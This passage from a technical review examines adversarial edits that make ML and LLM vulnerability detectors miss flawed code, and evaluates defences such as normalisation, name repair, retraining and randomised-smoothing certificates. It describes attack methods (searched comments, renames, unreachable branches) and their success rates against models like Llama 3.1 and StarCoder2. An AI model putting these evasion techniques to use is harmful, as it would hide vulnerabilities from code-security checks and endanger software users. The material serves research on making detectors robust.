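Some models are biased towards calling code vulnerable, others towards calling it safe. *TREAT* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both functions in 72.4% of PrimeVul pairs, while Qwen2.5-72B cleared both in 81.3%. This kind of bias can raise the usual summary scores. On a test set that is half vulnerable, flagging everything gives an F1 score of 67%. Across the 42 combinations of model and test set that Cichoń and Dmitruk compared, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions (0.86)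 and barely with how often it classified both correctly (0.16).

### Weighing the explanations

The changed verdicts probably don't come from detectors behaving erratically on unfamiliar text, such as the odd names and comments found by search. Random text is just as unfamiliar, but it changed far fewer verdicts than searched text of the same length. The edits by Sun and colleagues also never turned a correct "benign" verdict into a false alarm, while erratic behaviour should produce mistakes in both directions.

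Familiar text can also lower accuracy. When Risse and Böhme put code from the training set into comments in the test functions, accuracy fell by 2.1 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Extra whitespace lowered it by less than one point. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a long comment may push part of a function past a model's input limit. Unfamiliarity probably contributes in some cases, such as SLODA's statements, but it can't be the main reason for most of these results.

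Risse and Böhme also found that randomly renaming a function or its parameters lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, although renames chosen by a search changed most of CodeBERT's correct verdicts on the same dataset. Reliance on surface features could explain both results. If some names raise the score and others lower it, random renames will correct about as many verdicts as they spoil. A search keeps only the names that move the score in the wrong direction.

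Poor calibration is a weaker explanation. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the functions it scores at 0.8 really are vulnerable. Correcting the scores with a formula that keeps them in the same order, and moving the threshold to match, changes no verdict on either the original or the edited code, so poor calibration can't explain why an edit works. It can explain why a score above 0.9999 is a poor guide to how safe a verdict is from edits. A badly placed threshold can also leave many programs with small margins.

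The evidence fits surface features best, with the margin determining how much of a push each program needs. It is still mostly circumstantial. A better experiment would start with a detector that does well on pairs and whose training data is public. Researchers would record each function's log-odds and then add comments of equal length in the same place. Some comments would use words common in sound training code, some would use words common in vulnerable code, and some would use rare words. The explanations predict different results:

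- If small margins are enough, the functions closest to the threshold will flip, whatever the words.
- If unfamiliarity matters most, rare words will move the scores furthest, and not in a consistent direction.
- If surface features matter most, common words will move the scores towards the label they accompanied in training.

The researchers could then train a second copy of the detector with the comments shuffled among the training functions, so that no word in a comment correlates with either label. If surface features are the cause, the new comments should affect this copy much less. The copy would also have to do as well as the first on the pairs, because a detector can become less sensitive to comments simply by reacting less to every edit, including the repair.

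## Do defences stop small changes, and can a safe limit be proved?

Some defences remove an edit before the model receives the code. If a tool deletes every comment first, the model receives the same input whether an added comment has one word or a thousand, so the comment cannot change the verdict. Other defences leave the edit in place and try to make the model less sensitive to it, which is harder to do reliably.

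### Edits that count as zero

A normaliser rewrites a program x into a standard form, N(x). If an edited program x′ has the same standard form, so that N(x) = N(x′), the detector receives the same input for both and gives the same verdict, as long as its answers don't vary between runs. So an edit that the normaliser removes completely can't fool the detector, whatever its size.

This guarantee holds even when there is no limit on the total size of the attacker's change. In *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues define an attacker by the kinds of change it may make rather than by how far the altered program may be from the original, and they let it repeat those changes any number of times. A normaliser that undoes every single permitted change also undoes any sequence of them.

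Sun and colleagues tested a simple normaliser that deletes comments and preprocessor lines. On the three language models they tried, it cut the success rate of attacks using comments, skipped blocks or unused macros to zero. Attacks using renaming or unreachable branches worked as well as before.

Stripping does not solve the problem for StarCoder2, because unreachable branches and renames survive it. When Sun and colleagues searched for the text of these edits on StarCoder2 itself, unreachable branches changed 33% of verdicts and renames changed 16%. Each edit changed less than 2% when the text came from a search on another model.

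Stripping comments also changes some predictions on unedited code, because these models were trained on code with comments. *CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that mismatch by normalising the training code as well as the code under test. It stopped 95.33% of attacks on average across three attack methods, three models and three tasks. Two of the methods rename variables, and the third adds dead code and restructures the program. Some attacks still worked, so CoDefense evidently doesn't always reduce the original and edited programs to the same standard form. The average also includes tasks other than vulnerability detection, which may be easier or harder to defend.

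Standardising names by replacing them all with placeholders barely lowered accuracy in the experiment by Li, Qi and colleagues, but the way the placeholders are numbered can magnify a small edit. Suppose a normaliser numbers the toy function's variables in order of appearance, so that `src` becomes `VAR1` and `buf` becomes `VAR3`. An unused variable declared above `buf` would take the name `VAR3`, and the numbers for `buf` and `i` would each go up by one. The edit adds five tokens to the source but changes 14 in the detector's input, because all nine occurrences of `buf` and `i` are renamed too. A normaliser should therefore delete unused variables before it numbers the rest.

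No normaliser can remove every harmless edit, because it would have to decide whether any two programs behave identically, which no program can do. It can remove only the kinds of edit that its designers anticipated.

### Repairing suspicious names

Mu and colleagues' defence, EP-Shield, replaces only the identifiers that don't fit their role in a program. To build it, they had GPT-4 rename the identifiers in tens of thousands of adversarial examples and kept the repairs that restored the attacked model's correct answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 46,000 of these repairs and on GPT-4's ratings of how natural the code looked. When EP-Shield gives a program a low rating, it treats the program as a probable attack and replaces the ill-fitting names.

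EP-Shield stopped about 95% of the renaming attacks on vulnerability detection, and more than 85% of attacks with patterns that weren't in its training data. It probably wouldn't interfere with much ordinary code, since unedited programs rarely get low ratings.

EP-Shield forces new names to look ordinary, but it doesn't limit how many names an attacker can change. The attacks in the study chose names to fool the detector and didn't also try to get past EP-Shield. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, a search restricted to names similar to the originals was only a little less successful, so an attacker who searched only among names that EP-Shield accepts might do almost as well as before. EP-Shield also doesn't cover comments, dead code or restructuring.

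### Retraining on edited code

Sun and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on flawed functions, in their original form and with each of five edits, plus 500 sound functions. They tested the retrained model on functions it had not seen, then searched again for effective text against it, as a determined attacker would.

| Edit | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
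| Skipped block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Unreachable branch | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Renamed identifier | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| At least one of the five | 99.9% | 96.1% |

Retraining almost eliminated the effect of comments but made renaming succeed twice as often, even though the training data included renamed functions. Results on the original Llama varied between searches with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the rise is too large to be ordinary variation of that kind. The model may now depend more on names because it has learned to ignore comments, or retraining may have made effective names easier to find.

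After retraining, the share of flaws that Llama caught in unedited code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model being too inclined to label code "vulnerable", but that would raise the share. Of 1,000 flawed functions, the original model would catch about 310, and fewer than one of those detections would survive all five edits. The retrained model would catch about 247, and roughly 10 would survive, which is an improvement but still offers little useful protection.

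Duan and colleagues report a more favourable result. They fine-tuned models on examples from their own attack, Strike, and performance improved against edits from other attacks too, with no loss on unedited code. However, they measured this on fixed sets of edited programs. A retrained model can learn to handle those edits and still be fooled by new ones, which only a fresh search can reveal. Sun and colleagues might have missed the rise in renaming if they had reused the old names, although comments would have seemed a solved problem in either kind of test.

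### Does protection carry over to other edits?

Training on one kind of edit can give some protection against another. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, compared two retraining methods on CodeBERT. RoPGen trains on code rewritten in other coding styles, while SPACE makes worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Three attacks (MHM, ALERT and CODA) changed an average of 42.4% of verdicts before retraining, 21.8% after RoPGen and 27.3% after SPACE. SPACE therefore reduced the attacks' success by about a third without training on any real renames.

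There is much less evidence about edit size. Nobody in these studies trained a detector on edits of one size and then searched for successful edits of another. ZigZag generalised to unfamiliar transformations, but they came from the same tool and were all large. Li and colleagues left open whether ZigZag would withstand small edits. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested ZigZag, so their results don't answer this question.

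One could test whether edit size matters by training three copies of the same detector, one each on edits of at most 3, 10 and 50 tokens, then running a new search for edits that fool each copy at all three limits. If a copy trained on long edits still failed at the three-token limit, size would evidently matter. All the edits should be of the same kind, because otherwise a difference between renames and rewritten loops could look like an effect of size.

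### Failed attacks and complete checks

A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that, months before a major machine-learning conference in 2018, stronger attacks had broken six of nine defences accepted for it. Researchers defeated another 13 defences shortly afterwards.

If the list of possible edits is finite, one can show by testing them all that none fools the detector. The toy function has four variables, so with 30 possible new names for each, testing every change of one or two names takes 5,520 checks.

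Checking every combination takes longer. Each variable can keep its name or take one of 30 others, so a function with four variables has 31⁴ = 923,521 versions, including the original. At a hundredth of a second per version, roughly the speed that Han and colleagues measured for CodeBERT, checking them all takes about two and a half hours. A function with 20 variables has 31²⁰ versions, about 7 × 10²⁹, and checking them would take far longer than the age of the universe.

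Arbitrary edits are even harder to check exhaustively. Huang and colleagues calculate that testing every change of up to 128 bytes to a file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries to the detector. Their own method uses about a thousand queries to produce a certificate, which guarantees that no edit up to a stated size will change the detector's verdict on a particular input.

### Randomised smoothing

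The method is called randomised smoothing, and it replaces a detector's single verdict with a vote over many damaged copies of the program. In Huang and colleagues' version, RS-Del, the damage consists only of deletions:

1. Make a copy of the program and delete each token with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the detector on what is left and record its label.
3. Repeat this many times and take the most common label as the verdict.
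4. From a fresh set of copies, calculate a cautious lower estimate of the share that get this label.
5. Convert that estimate into the largest number of token changes that cannot reverse the vote.

An ordinary detector does badly on code with parts missing, so Huang and colleagues also train it on such code. The estimate in step 4 must be cautious because it comes from a sample. If the detector labels all 100 copies "vulnerable", one can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is at least 93.3%.

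The reasoning behind step 5 is short when the attacker only replaces tokens. Suppose they replace r of them. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r replacements, and the damaged copy is then identical to one made from the original program. The detector has to give both the same label. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − pʳ, can get a different label. If μ is the share of "vulnerable" votes for the original, the share μ′ for the edited program satisfies

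μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

The verdict can't change while the right-hand side is above one half. Solving for r gives

r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the attacker also inserts and deletes tokens, so the limit applies to edit distance. Their proof compares the two programs using their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps.

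With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.933, the formula gives 5.4, so no edit of five or fewer tokens can change the vote, regardless of what the attacker knows about the detector or how long they search.

### From malware to source code

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where a model reads a Windows program as a sequence of bytes and labels it malicious or benign. The table shows their results on one dataset. The third column shows the highest value the formula could give if every vote agreed, and the last column applies the same deletion rate to the toy function's 52 tokens.

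| Bytes deleted | Median certified limit | Highest possible limit | Accuracy on unedited files | Toy function tokens left, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.9% | 52 |
| 90% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes | 97.1% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes | 98.1% | 0.5 |
| 99.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes | 96.5% | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes | 83.7% | 0.05 |

The median limits are close to the formula's maximum, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous for most files. The model was still 96.5% accurate with 99.5% of the bytes deleted. On a second dataset, accuracy fell faster, from 98.9% to 86.9% with 99% deleted.

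The median certified limit of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a file, and many attacks change more than that. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without restricting their size, and four made edits far larger than the certified limit. RS-Del still had the lowest attack success rate in four of the six cases, so smoothing can help even against edits beyond that limit.

This method will probably work much less well on single functions than on whole files. Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte file leaves about 1,250 bytes, and signs of malicious code may be spread throughout the file. Deleting 90% of the toy function leaves about five tokens. The flaw depends on the buffer's size, 16, which would be missing from nine copies out of ten. A detector could hardly recognise the overflow from such fragments and would have to guess from the remaining words.

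Lowering the deletion rate doesn't solve this. At p = 0.5, half the function remains, but the formula can't certify a change of more than one token even if the vote is unanimous. Two later methods for text might adapt better to code. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes whole tokens instead of bytes, and *AdaptDel* (2025) replaces the fixed deletion rate with an adaptable one. But any deletion-based method must leave enough of the function for the flaw to remain visible.

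### What a limit in tokens covers

Suppose the toy function had a certified limit of five tokens. The certificate would cover renaming `buf`, which changes three tokens, but not renaming `i`, which changes six, although a programmer would consider each rename one small edit. Successful attacks by Štorek and colleagues renamed fewer than two identifiers on average but changed nearly 10 places. To certify a change of 10 tokens, a detector would have to delete more than 93% of the code, even if its votes were unanimous.

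The same certificate would cover some edits that it shouldn't. For example, changing `buf[16]` to `buf[96]` replaces only one token but can remove the flaw. If a detector flags the original and is certified against one-token changes, it must also flag the repaired version.

Huang and colleagues describe the same difficulty for text. "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, so a classifier of meaning that is certified against one-word changes must give both the same label and get one wrong. In vulnerability detection, the certified limit must be smaller than the shortest repair, or the detector will mislabel either the vulnerable function or the repaired one. If adding the eight-token line `if (len > 16) return;` repairs a function, a correct detector can have a certified limit of at most seven tokens for that function, and less if there is a shorter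 repair.

Malware detection suffers less from this problem because small, random changes rarely make a malicious program harmless, and defenders usually don't mind flagging broken malware. But programmers often fix vulnerabilities with small changes, and they need the detector's verdict to change when they do.

### Limits counted in names

Counting renamed identifiers instead of tokens avoids both difficulties. A rename counts as one change however often the name occurs, and a consistent rename never repairs a flaw. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) describes an early form of smoothing for code, in which identifiers are renamed at random. It uses the resulting votes to judge whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, not to certify a limit.

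Sun and colleagues also tried random renaming without a certificate. They made five copies of each function, renamed up to two identifiers in each copy, and took a majority vote. This barely reduced the success of a searched rename:

| Detector | Success without voting | Success with voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% | 8.9 points |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% | 2.7 points |
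| StarCoder2-15B | 16.3% | 14.6% | 1.6 points |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the searched names withstand small random changes. A simpler explanation is that the random renames usually missed the attacker's name. In a function with 10 names, renaming two at random has a 20% chance of replacing the attacker's. Voting works only if at least three of the five copies get the right verdict, and the chance of replacing the attacker's name in that many is about 6%. So even if every replacement restored the right verdict, voting would recover only about 6% of the hidden flaws in such functions. In the experiment it recovered between 3% and 21%, depending on the detector.

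Han and colleagues used much more noise in their defence, EnBecome, which makes 100 copies of a function, changes characters in 90% of the identifiers in each, and takes a majority vote of the detector's predictions. It cut the average success rate of the MHM, ALERT and CODA attacks against CodeBERT from 42.4% to 9.7%. The abstract reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy, but the paper's table shows accuracy rising by that amount, from 61.86% to 62.15%. Either way, the detector was wrong on more than a third of the unedited functions.

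Han and colleagues also derive what they describe as the first certificate for neural code models. Take a function with 10 names and suppose that each copy keeps one of them and hides the other nine. If the attacker has renamed r of the 10, the name that a copy keeps is one of theirs with probability r/10. Otherwise, the copy is identical to one made from the original program. Let g be the share of copies of the original that get the right label. Leaving sampling error aside, Han and colleagues' certificate says that the verdict is safe as long as

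g × (1 − r/10) > 1/2

With g = 0.8, this allows three renames. But the formula assumes that whether a copy gets the right label is independent of whether it keeps a renamed identifier. That may not hold, since the detector might be right mostly on copies that keep those particular identifiers. Without the assumption, we have to subtract all of r/10 from g, which allows only two renames.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes names are hidden completely, while EnBecome alters only some of their characters. If an attacker renames `buf` to `tmp`, a copy might contain `bQf` before the rename and `tQp` after it, so the detector's inputs still differ. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to apply to the system Han and colleagues tested. They report an average certified limit of 1.63 names out of 6.55 for vulnerability detection, but this is better read as an estimate than as a proven limit.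 Even a proven average of 1.63 would not guarantee that every function withstands one rename, because some functions could have a limit of zero.

Replacing the chosen names with a fixed placeholder would fix the mismatch. Hiding every name in every copy this way would make all the copies identical and the vote unnecessary. The defence would then be an ordinary normaliser, with a guarantee that covers any number of renames. The strongest provable defence against renaming is therefore also one of the simplest, provided that the detector works well enough without names. It does not protect against a rewritten loop or an unreachable branch.
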